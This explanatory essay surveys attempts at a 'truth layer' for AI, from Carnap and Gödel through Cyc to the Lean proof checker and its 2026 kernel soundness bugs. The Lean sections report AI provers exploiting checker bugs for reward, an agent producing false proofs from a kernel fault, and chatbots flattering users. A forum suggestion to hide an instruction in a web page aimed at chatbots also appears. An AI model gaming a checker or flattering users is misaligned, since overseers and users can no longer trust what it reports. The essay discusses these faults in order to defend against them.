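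Pigliucci accepts that no short list of conditions separates science from pseudoscience, but he still thinks the distinction is useful. People use the word "game" without trouble, although no single feature, such as having a winner, defines all games. He proposes rating fields on two scales, empirical support and theoretical understanding. Particle physics is high on both and astrology is low on both, while superstring theory has sophisticated mathematics but no new evidence behind it. He suggests that fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, could make these ratings precise. Someone would first have to find a way to measure support and understanding, and he expects the details to be controversial.

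According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angelo Fasce collected 70 criteria for identifying pseudoscience from 21 published lists in 2017. Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto later proposed giving each criterion a weight and setting a threshold, but nobody seems to have a principled way to choose the weights. Maarten Boudry suggests looking for the tricks that make an unreliable doctrine seem reliable, because these tricks are fewer than the ways of being wrong and are similar across subjects.

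The word is also worth keeping. The same entry compares a palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's with a creationist who believes people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex*. Both are wrong, but the palaeontologist will probably accept strong arguments, whereas the creationist has ready-made ways to avoid them.

Sven Ove Hansson objects to the word "demarcation", which comes from marking national borders, because recognising pseudoscience takes knowledge of the subject, whereas anyone can see which side of a marked border a house stands on.

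### What Gödel and Tarski proved

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in September 1930 at a conference in Königsberg that the Circle had helped organise. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Every such system has a sentence in its own language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

The proof begins by giving every formula and every derivation a number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. Gödel then constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". For a system that proves only true statements, the argument is short:

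1. If the system proved G, then G would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood.
2. So the system does not prove G.
3. That is what G states, so G is true.
4. The negation of G is therefore false, and the system does not prove that either.

Adding G as an axiom produces a stronger system that has its own unprovable sentence. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

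Alfred Tarski, a logician from Warsaw who visited the Circle, proved a related result about truth. In the standard language of arithmetic, no formula True(n) holds for exactly the numbers that encode that language's true sentences. If there were one, a logician could construct a sentence L that is true exactly when True does not hold for L's number, so L would be true if and only if it was not true. A richer language can define truth for the original language, but not for itself.

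These theorems rule out a complete layer for arithmetic, because no program can list axioms that imply every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods. A sound layer can still cover part of arithmetic. A checker can verify every step of each proof it accepts, and abstain when it finds neither a proof nor a disproof. Some narrower subjects do allow a complete layer. In 1929, Mojżesz Presburger showed that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms and that a mechanical procedure can decide every sentence in it.

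The theorems also have little to do with most missing facts. If a database has no entry about rings around Mars, it's because nobody entered one.

### Carnap's reply: axioms belong to chosen frameworks

Carnap responded to Gödel by arguing that arithmetic needs an infinite series of ever richer languages and reasoning with infinitely many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logicians today usually count reasoning as purely formal only if a computer could carry it out. A proof checker can handle any one of Carnap's languages, but it cannot complete an infinite argument.

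His broader answer was the principle of tolerance, which he published in 1934. People may choose whatever logic and axioms they like as long as they state the rules clearly. These choices form a framework, and the axioms hold relative to it. Whether the framework is consistent is an objective question, but people decide whether to adopt it on practical grounds, by how well it serves its purpose. For example, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in school geometry, and physicists do not contradict this when they use a different geometry for general relativity.

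This weakens part of Quine's attack, since Carnap had already accepted that scientists may replace a framework. Quine also objected that nothing distinguished Carnap's "semantical rules" from other true statements except that they appeared under the heading "Semantical Rules". Carnap replied that he was designing precise languages, not describing how people use ordinary ones, and that a designer may decide which statements count as rules.

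This describes software well, since a statement is an axiom of a truth layer because someone put it there. Carnap allowed frameworks to include physical laws, which scientists could revise like anything else. Howland can build a framework in which a particle's surface has 84 bits, but any predictions that follow from it still have to agree with measurements. Carnap said little about how to choose between frameworks, because he thought that practical choice lay outside his work as a logician.

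### A modern version

David Chalmers takes up Carnap's project in *Constructing the World* (2012) but doesn't require definitions. He asks whether an ideal reasoner who knew a limited class of basic truths could work out all the others without further observation. He points out that philosophers have never agreed on a definition of "knowledge", but people can usually judge whether someone knew something if they have enough detail about the case. If the same is true of "is at", Carnap did not need to define it.

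Chalmers's main proposal for the base includes all truths of physics and all truths about conscious experience. It also contains a few facts that locate the reasoner, such as "I am this person" and "now is this time", and a statement that this is all there is. "Mars has no rings" depends on that final statement, because a list of things that exist does not by itself rule out further things.

Chalmers answers Quine by distinguishing between changing one's mind about a fact and changing what one means by a word. Suppose a woman says how strongly she would believe a statement given certain evidence, but when the evidence turns up, her degree of belief is quite different. If she has reasoned perfectly and learned nothing else, Chalmers concludes that her words have changed their meaning. People can therefore revise any sentence, as Quine held, but some conclusions still follow from the base by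 reasoning alone as long as the meanings stay the same. A follower of Quine could reply that "reasoned perfectly" needs as much explanation as "analytic" did.

Even if Chalmers is right, nobody could build a truth layer from his base. The base would have to include the physical state of the whole universe and every conscious experience in it, and the reasoner would need unlimited computing power.

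## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense as axioms

Cyc is an AI system that draws conclusions from common-sense knowledge, which its staff write by hand as logical statements. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the project in July 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies. From 1995 he continued it at his own company, Cycorp, until his death in August 2023.

Carnap tried to build the concepts of science from one person's experience, whereas Lenat began with what every adult takes for granted, for example that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC* that writers leave such statements out of books because readers would find them confusing or insulting. A program needs them even to read a newspaper. For example, in "The police arrested the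 demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators, although the grammar stays the same.

Lenat planned to write roughly a million axioms by hand. He hoped this would give Cyc enough knowledge to begin learning from text in the mid-1990s. He wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd started "knowing we had little chance of success".

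### Writing the axioms and what they cost

Cycorp's ontologists, the staff who write the axioms, look for places where an author relies on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns do not. The ontologist writes this down and then generalizes it as far as possible, for example to "animals have heads".

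General rules save Cyc's ontologists work. Cyc would need on the order of a hundred million rules to tell apart the 10,000 most common types of living things pair by pair. The ontologists instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, by which Cyc assumes that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

By 1995 the team had spent about 100 person-years and entered about a million axioms. Lenat and Marcus put the effort by 2023 at 2,000 person-years and the knowledge base at tens of millions of assertions. Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long critical history of the project, gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million, or about $7 a rule. Together, these figures imply roughly 10,000 rules per person-year up to 1995 and 15,000 over the whole project. These averages are rough because the totals include work on the software, but they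 do not suggest that rules took much less labor to write as Cyc grew. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell.

Lenat thought the number of assertions was a poor measure of progress. One rule stating that professions are mostly separate can replace a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons".

### What an assertion contains

Cyc's axioms are in CycL, a formal language that Lenat's team developed for the project in the 1980s. Lenat and Marcus write the rule that people love their children in standard logical notation:

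(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". The formula means that for every x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y.

According to Cycorp, each assertion in Cyc includes a sentence, a truth value, and a microtheory, which is the context in which the sentence has that truth value. If a person or program entered the assertion directly, Cyc also records who or what entered it and when.

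Some parents do not love their children, so Cyc's rule that parents love their children has the truth value "default true", which means true unless an exception applies. Most of Cyc's rules have this value. *CSE 663 Term Project*, a student report on Cyc, explains that a stronger value is normally reserved for statements that are true by definition.

Lenat first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty. He abandoned the idea because dozens of people were inventing numbers such as 0.99982 for hundreds of thousands of rules, and nobody knew whether the numbers were right. The ontologists now state directly, where necessary, that one assertion is more likely than another.

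CycL can also express distinctions that a simple knowledge graph cannot. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they do not all share one mother. In CycL the two sentences have different forms:

- There is a king x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king.
- For every Swede y, there is a mother x such that x is y's mother.

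### How Cyc derives an answer

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program temporarily assumes that the answer is no and combines its rules until it finds a contradiction. With p for the parent and d for the daughter, the main steps are:

1. d is p's daughter, and p sees d take her first step. (the situation)
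2. d is p's child. (A daughter is a child.)
3. p loves d. (People love their children.)
4. p knows that d is taking her first step. (People who see an event know who is doing what.)
5. The step is a significant accomplishment. (First steps are significant accomplishments for people.)
6. p is happy. (People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.)
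7. p is smiling. (People smile when something makes them happy.)

Line 7 contradicts the temporary assumption, so the program drops the assumption and answers yes. If the user asks why, the program can show the whole list and where each rule came from.

The trace does not make the conclusion certain, because the rules have exceptions. If each of the six rules held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. Even if each step held 99% of the time, a hundred independent steps would all hold only about 37% of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because real rules are not independent. Lenat and Marcus also warn about long chains of rules that are only usually true, and they call Cyc's results strong arguments rather than proofs.

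Rules with exceptions can also support conflicting answers. Suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most residents of the city of Vitoria speak Basque at home, and that Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc collects the arguments on both sides and gives priority to the more specific one, so it answers that Fred speaks Basque.

Speed was a harder problem, because a general theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of any statement in the language, was far too slow for CycL. More than a million queries in a row that reached Cyc's general prover ran out of time, and the team turned it off around 2013. Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised modules. One handles chains of locations and stores the results in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without following every link between them. Cyc stops if no combination of modules finds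 an answer within the time allowed, so it can miss conclusions that follow from its own axioms.

### Microtheories

At first the ontologists put all assertions into one pool. Each statement had to make sense without any context, and this proved unworkable. For example, "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts" is a good rule of thumb, but it is wrong during heart surgery and in total darkness. The team then divided the knowledge base into microtheories, also called contexts. According to *Microtheories*, an account of Cyc's design, the team added these relatively late, when the knowledge base already held many assertions.

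A microtheory has two parts, as Cycorp's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998) describes: assumptions and content. The rule about noses belongs to a context that assumes enough light and people who can see. The darkness context contains the assertion "You cannot see anything". To move an assertion from one context to another, Cyc must bring along any assumptions that the new context lacks:

If A holds in context 1, context 2 receives "if the missing assumptions hold, then A".

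The darkness context therefore receives the rule "If there is enough light, you can usually see people's noses". The rule does not conflict with "You cannot see anything", because there is no light in that context.

Contexts can also describe fiction, such as Lenat's example of a context in which vampires exist. An ontologist could assert there that Dracula is a vampire, and assert in the real-world context that there are no vampires. In a single pool, these statements would contradict each other, and ordinary logic could then derive anything, as with the contradictory axioms about Mars. Separate contexts prevent this as long as Cyc does not use both statements in the same derivation. Lenat and Marcus describe a similar case in which Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer in the real-world context that there are none.

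Contexts can inherit from one another. The context for Canadian professional hockey, for example, inherits from those for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period after 1900 and the real world. Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts by 2023, and it could create others by combining them. Some contexts contain the beliefs of a particular person or group.

Combining contexts requires further rules. Suppose the context for Bram Stoker's novel contains "Dracula is a vampire" and one for folklore contains "If Dracula is a vampire, he drinks blood". It may be reasonable to conclude that Dracula drinks blood in the novel's context, but not in the real-world context. According to Lenat and Marcus, deciding where such a conclusion belongs is one of the most important parts of reasoning about contexts.

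Cyc therefore requires only local consistency. Two microtheories may contradict each other, as an everyday theory of physics and a formal one might. Even within a microtheory, only the exceptionless statements must be consistent, because default rules can support opposite conclusions, as they did for Fred. When a new assertion appears to contradict an old one, software alerts the ontologist, who can often resolve the conflict by assigning the two to different contexts, such as different years.

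### What this means for a single fixed layer

Cyc's history is evidence against a truth layer that is a single list of statements that hold everywhere. Lenat and Marcus think only a few sorts of things are true without exception and always will be. Their examples are the spelling of "misspell", the sum of two integers and the rules of chess, though they note that chess gained a 75-move rule in 2014. A layer restricted to permanent truths could check arithmetic, but it would contain very little about people, medicine or politics.

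Once a layer has contexts, a person or a program must choose the right one for each question. "Is Dracula a vampire?" is probably about the novel, while "Could a vampire have bitten me?" is about the real world. If the system chooses the fictional context for the second question, it can return a false answer with a flawless trace. The choice of context is therefore part of the trusted base.

The same applies to pseudoscience. Cyc could keep homeopathic doctrine in a context for what homeopaths believe, but if an editor placed it in the real-world context, Cyc would present it as fact. Microtheories, like Carnap's frameworks, record which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but people still have to decide which assumptions describe the world.

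### Lenat and Marcus's proposal for language models

Lenat wrote his 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. They argue that these systems produce plausible text without reliable knowledge, reasoning or models of the world. In one of their examples, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent paper to support a medical claim, attributing it to a real journal and to researchers who had published there.

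They list sixteen abilities that a trustworthy general AI needs:

- It should deduce, generalise from examples, draw analogies, infer the best explanation and weigh arguments for and against.
- It should handle words such as "every" and "some", phrases such as "hopes that" and "believes that", and differences of context.
- It should revise its conclusions when new information arrives, explain its answers down to their sources, and have an accurate picture of what it does and does not know.
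- It should model what other people know and follow explicit ethical principles.
- It should be fast enough, have the language and physical skills its task requires, and have broad and deep knowledge.

In their view, the language models of 2023 struggled with most of these but did well on breadth and speed. They admit that Cyc is often too slow, that its knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, and that it handles ordinary English much less well than a chatbot. They therefore propose five ways to combine the two:

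1. Cyc could challenge a language model's claims and help to reject false ones.
2. It could generate millions or billions of common-sense statements for training models, and remove false statements from other training text.
3. A language model could translate English into CycL, and Cyc could correct the translations and add them to its knowledge base.
4. Cyc could draw new conclusions from what has come up in a conversation, for the language model to put into English.
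5. Cyc could supply the reasons and sources for an answer.

The paper reports no test of a combined system. The closest it comes is one example in which GPT-3 translated an English question into CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in September 2022. GPT-3's translation had the date touching the object, got several predicates wrong, and included nothing to represent "you". Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such output more easily than it could translate the English from scratch. Newer models may well translate better, but anyone using Cyc to check a model's output would need to know how often the translation is wrong, and one example cannot establish that.

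The paper's evidence that Cyc can supply explanations comes from a medical project that did not involve a language model. Researchers had found correlations between mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc used its axioms to search for a chain of causes behind each correlation. One chain of about ten steps led from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also predicted slightly raised levels of active vitamin D, which researchers could test against patient records.

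Cyc's common sense would work best against fabrications that contradict it. A 1995 prototype could flag personnel records that showed employees starting work before they were born. The made-up medical paper breaks no such rule, since real researchers do publish in real journals. To catch it, Cyc would have to search a database of publications, and Lenat and Marcus explain that Cyc looks up most particular facts in outside sources. A strict filter based on default rules would also reject true exceptions, such as a report of a calf born with two heads.

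Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024) outlined a similar loop in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*. It checks a model's answers against a formal description of one subject, but they did not test it either.

### Critics and defenders

The philosopher Jack Copeland was an early critic. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), he examined how Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha dealt with substances, causality, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem (roughly, how to represent what an action leaves unchanged). He found their solutions "disappointingly weak". Copeland thought Lenat had badly underestimated the task, as shown by his prediction of human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by the early years of the twenty-first century.

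Liu reaches a similar verdict with nearly three more decades of evidence. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon learn on its own, but it never did so in the way he had described. Cyc has no results on public benchmarks, and outside researchers found it hard to use. Cycorp kept much of the system secret and removed most of its public material around 2015. As far as Liu could tell, the company's commercial products used standard methods that larger firms also offered, and there was no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave those products an advantage.

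Guha, who later worked at Google, defends the project in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. He credits Cyc with many new ideas, including ways to represent context and to reason on a large scale, and thinks that techniques rooted in it have affected most people's lives. The article lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among the organisations that asked Cyc for help. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) "wholeheartedly" agrees with Lenat that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world.

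These replies support Cyc's influence and basic aim but do not address the complaint about benchmarks. A list of clients does not show how often the answers were right or whether a simpler system would have done as well. Lenat wrote in 1995 that nobody knew how far users could get without Cyc's common sense and that experience would settle the question. Language models have since learned to handle much everyday language without hand-written axioms. It is still unknown whether such axioms would make their answers more reliable, because nobody has published the comparison.

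### Cycorp and open alternatives today

Cycorp turned from research towards business customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a partner company, Lucid, was working to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", a type of heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it chose each patient. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) advertised Cyc to companies as "Trusted, Transparent, Actually Intelligent". According to Liu, commercial work has funded the company since 2016. Little is publicly known about Cycorp's work in 2025 and 2026, and the full knowledge base and reasoning software remain proprietary.

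Cycorp released OpenCyc, a free subset of Cyc's knowledge base, to the public in 2002. Its last version, from 2012, had about 239,000 concepts and two million facts, but most of the facts only recorded which categories things belong to. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying that people had mistaken it for the whole system.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adopts Lenat and Marcus's sixteen abilities, adds two more and proposes a different reasoning program from Cyc. It describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm" and suggests that Cyc's closed design may be one reason. Outsiders cannot inspect all of Cyc's axioms, so even with a complete trace of an answer, they must rely on Cycorp to know whether Cyc left out a rule, such as an exception, that would have changed it.

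## Lean: a proof checker as the truth layer of mathematics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to Lean's reference manual, the aim is to combine automatic tools with a small proof-checking program that other people can independently reimplement.

A truth layer has its best chance in mathematics, because a theorem, unlike Cyc's rules about everyday life, has no exceptions and can be settled by definitions and proof without observation. Mathematicians also have a practical need for a checker. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which nobody can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust.

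Lean's main library, Mathlib, has more than 270,000 theorems in about 2.2 million lines of code, according to de Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. More than 750 people have contributed to it.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In a programming language, a type describes what sort of thing an expression is. For example, 2 + 1 has the type "natural number". Lean extends this idea to logic by treating a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a term, or expression, of that type. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement.

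The last step of the argument about Mars uses the statement "if Mars is a planet, then Mars has rings." In Lean, this statement is the type of a function that takes a proof that Mars is a planet and returns a proof that Mars has rings. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* present the rule of logic used in this step as ordinary function application. If someone gave the function a proof that Mars is a moon, the types would not match and the kernel would reject the term.

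De Moura, in *Lean*, gives a tiny proof that 3 is odd. With the definition it needs, it looks like this:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines n as odd if there is a natural number k such that n = 2k + 1. The second line states that 3 is odd and proves it:

1. A proof of "there is a k such that 3 = 2k + 1" is a pair. It consists of a number and a proof that the equation holds for that number.
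2. The first part of the pair is 1, so the second part must prove 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.
3. "decide" is a tactic, which is a program that builds proofs. It calculates the right-hand side, finds that the equation is true and builds a term that proves it.
4. The kernel checks that the whole pair has the type "3 is odd" and accepts it.

Now suppose someone writes 2 instead of 1. The second part must then prove 3 = 2 × 2 + 1, which is 3 = 5. The tactic evaluates this as false and stops with an error. Even if a bug made the tactic produce a proof of 3 = 3, the kernel would reject it because the pair needs a proof of 3 = 5. The number 3 is still odd, so the rejection shows only that this proof fails.

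Longer proofs work the same way. To prove that the square of an odd number n = 2k + 1 is odd, de Moura supplies the number 2k² + 2k and uses a tactic to confirm that n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

The kernel checks only the finished term, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model wrote it. *What is the kernel?* calls this the de Bruijn criterion. Users can ignore mistakes made during the search for a proof as long as the small program that checks the result is correct.

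### Three axioms, and any that a user adds

Mathematicians who use Lean normally rely on three axioms, which Lean's *Axioms* sets out:

- Two statements that each imply the other are equal.
- If a type has at least one member, one can choose a member of it.
- If one groups related objects together, related objects count as equal in the new grouping. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 and 13 become the same hour.

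Three axioms are enough because Lean's type system already contains much of what other systems state as axioms. David Sampson, replying to Boldt's *What can we prove* (2025), gives the example of the natural numbers, whose definition in Lean already includes zero and each number's successor.

Users can add axioms to Lean, which cannot check whether they are consistent. A user who adds a false statement as an axiom can prove 2 = 5 in one line. But Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, and a command lists them. Running it on a Lean version of the Mars proof would show "all planets have rings" among the axioms. The list also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and then shows an extra axiom for every theorem that depends on it.

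If nobody has found a proof or a disproof of a statement, Lean gives no verdict.

### How AI provers use the checker

An AI prover is a language model that writes proofs in Lean. Given a formal statement, it proposes a proof, which Lean either accepts or rejects with errors that often locate the bad step. After a rejection the model tries again, and the system releases only a proof that Lean has accepted. If the model uses a theorem that doesn't exist, the mathematical equivalent of an invented citation, Lean cannot find it and rejects the proof.

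Lean can also supply the reward during training. Developers have the model attempt many proofs and reinforce the ones that Lean accepts, so no human has to grade them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. A year later, Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems.

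Both uses depend on how strictly the developers check. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Niels Voss collected earlier failures. In one, a reader noticed that some proofs in the DeepSeek-Prover V2 paper were invalid. They had passed because a bug in an old version of Lean could leave gaps without a warning. Printing the axioms would have exposed them. If such a bug is present during training, the model gets the same reward for exploiting it as for a real proof, and may learn to look for others. Harmonic's Olympiad proofs had a milder problem: they used a shortcut in which Lean accepts the result of compiled code without verifying it. Kim Morrison had to review each use by hand before concluding that they were fine.

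Provers have since moved from contests to research. The timeline on Lean's website lists press reports from early 2026 that the company Axiom Math proved Fel's conjecture, an open problem in algebra, and that Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., was used to formalize a result about packing spheres in 24 dimensions. According to ZenML, a software company that publishes case studies, Axiom's prover uses reinforcement learning on Lean data and learns to split a goal into smaller ones and to backtrack. By May, peer-reviewed journals had accepted some of Axiom's work. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that these papers pair a proof for human readers with one that Lean can check.

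Around the start of September, Anthropic formalized all of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says this "hardly caused a stir". A few days later, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results stated in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, held back one of his results because Lean had not finished checking it.

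### The Stacks Project

In November 2026 Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the Stacks Project, an open reference work that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. The work covers college-level algebra through the most advanced parts of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by equations. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is roughly 2,100 lines per page and seven times the length of Mathlib. Length is a poor measure of content, though, because machine-written proofs may be much longer than necessary.

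The results in Stacks build on one another, so the agents had to keep thousands of definitions compatible. Axiom imposed a loose hierarchy and let the agents find tasks to do in parallel. At first, one of the company's Lean experts taught the agents what good definitions and code look like. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom said algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics until then.

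This is the closest thing so far to a large verified base that AI systems can build on. A prover can use any theorem in it without proving it again, and the kernel should reject false proofs. However, the figures come from the company, and it seems no one outside has published a review of the whole library. The kernel can check 16 million lines, but people still have to judge whether the definitions match those in Stacks, and a wrong definition would affect everything built on it.

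Axiom hopes that AI agents will eventually do science on such foundations, but the agents would also need empirical premises, which no library of mathematics contains.

### What a user still has to trust

Lean's guidance on validating proofs describes four checks, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem | Everything the file imports, including any axioms |
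| List of axioms | Gaps and extra axioms show up, even in earlier theorems | The honesty of the people who wrote the imported libraries |
| lean4checker | The kernel checks the stored proofs again, which catches some ways of bypassing it | That no imported library contains a very cunning attack |
| comparator, with an outside checker | The proof runs in isolation, and the program compares its theorem with a trusted copy of the statement | Lean's logic, the isolation, comparator itself, and that no bug affects all the checkers at once |

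All four also assume that the formal statement means what its author intended.

The guidance recommends the strictest check for proofs that may be malicious, and it counts unreviewed AI-written proofs among these. An AI prover can exploit a bug in the checker without intending any harm, because it tries many things until something passes. By this standard, the Stacks formalization calls for the strictest check. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the manual for the company's fast checking tool, warns that a creative adversary can make invalid proofs appear valid and recommends slower tools for untrusted code.

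### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The procedure then repeats with each result. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The file had no gaps, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. A user could have used such a proof to prove any statement, as with the contradictory axioms about Mars.

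The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions, so it could accept an expression with the wrong type. De Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attributes the fault to the program and not to the logic it implements. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 warn that the fault could also cause comparator to give a wrong result.

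An independent checker should have caught the false proof. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. It checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but a version from the week before accepted the Collatz file because of an unrelated bug of its own. The developers had already fixed that bug, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda was safe. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that lean4lean derives directly from the official code and probably shares some of its bugs.

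Nobody knows for certain how one file ended up passing both programs. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

### More faults, and more checks

The Collatz fault was one of several that summer. A week earlier, Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 had listed a fix for another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That fault did not affect comparator.

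After the Collatz affair, the developers reviewed the kernel again. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list twelve fixes and safeguards. Five repaired soundness faults, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz file. Two of these faults could also cause comparator to give a wrong result if the user ran it without an outside checker such as nanoda.

Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 list further faults, some of them found through OpenAI's internal models. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one, and an OpenAI agent then used it to produce two false proofs, both of which Nanoda rejected. But Nanoda accepted a false proof based on another fault, which the developers believe lean4lean does not have. So neither outside checker was better in every case, and it helped to have both. The August release also makes the kernel check some of the rules it generates, which it previously accepted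 without checking.

In September the security firm Trail of Bits found a fault outside Lean's kernel while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows blue check marks beside a very short, false proof of the theorem. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next one.

### Reasons for confidence

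None of these faults is known to have put a false theorem into Mathlib. Ordinary proofs could not trigger the Collatz fault, for example, because the part of Lean that users normally work with catches the ill-typed expression before it reaches the kernel. Someone had to send the definition to the kernel directly. A mathematician is very unlikely to hit a gap like this by accident.

A small kernel also makes repair practical. Once Gopinathan had a short proof of a contradiction, the developers knew the error was in one fairly small program, and they could fix it without revising the library. However, several of the summer's faults were in one of the kernel's more complicated parts, the code for inductive types, which are the definitions from which users build most mathematical objects. According to the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, other proof assistants, including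 Isabelle, have had soundness bugs too.

Lean has several kernels so that people can compare their results. Lean's June 2026 slides list four, with an open invitation to submit others. As a made-up example, if two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. The real risk from an AI prover is higher than this, because a prover that keeps searching until both checkers accept is in effect searching for cases where both fail.

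Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, and the work uncovered a soundness bug that the developers then fixed. Such a proof cannot remove every assumption, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Confidence in Lean's logic therefore has to come from outside Lean.

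The Lean FRO has also pledged to invest in more testing and additional independent checkers. De Moura founded the nonprofit with Sebastian Ullrich in 2023, and it has 20 engineers.

### Amateurs who present Lean files as proof

People outside mathematics have begun to use Lean to support claims that they have solved famous problems, though many of their Lean files do not compile. In December 2025, Jason Rute, a former mathematician, wrote on the Lean community's forum that hobbyists and cranks were turning to Lean just as AI tools were making Lean code easy to produce. He thought the community had no clear standard for judging the results.

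Rute did not want to turn outsiders away. He had twice seen complete outsiders prove theorems close to his field. Their proofs were unreadable, but mathematicians took the trouble to check them and found them correct. He hoped good guidance would help such people, as well as professional mathematicians new to Lean.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, expected the cranks to ignore any guidance and believe their chatbot, which has learned to flatter them. Patrick Stevens suggested having them paste the community's guidelines into the chatbot, since a good model might then find the faults in its own work. Someone else proposed hiding an instruction in the page to make the chatbot tell users they had failed. Stevens objected that this would be a lie and would deepen users' distrust of mathematicians.

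Timothy Chow thought the community should begin with famous conjectures. Experts can agree once on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis and use it to test every claimed proof. A minor lemma in a new paper has no such agreed statement, and an ordinary referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean version matches the text. Rute wanted a trusted file with the exact target statement for each open problem. He would not rule out extra axioms, such as an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but he thought each one made a proof twice as hard to trust.

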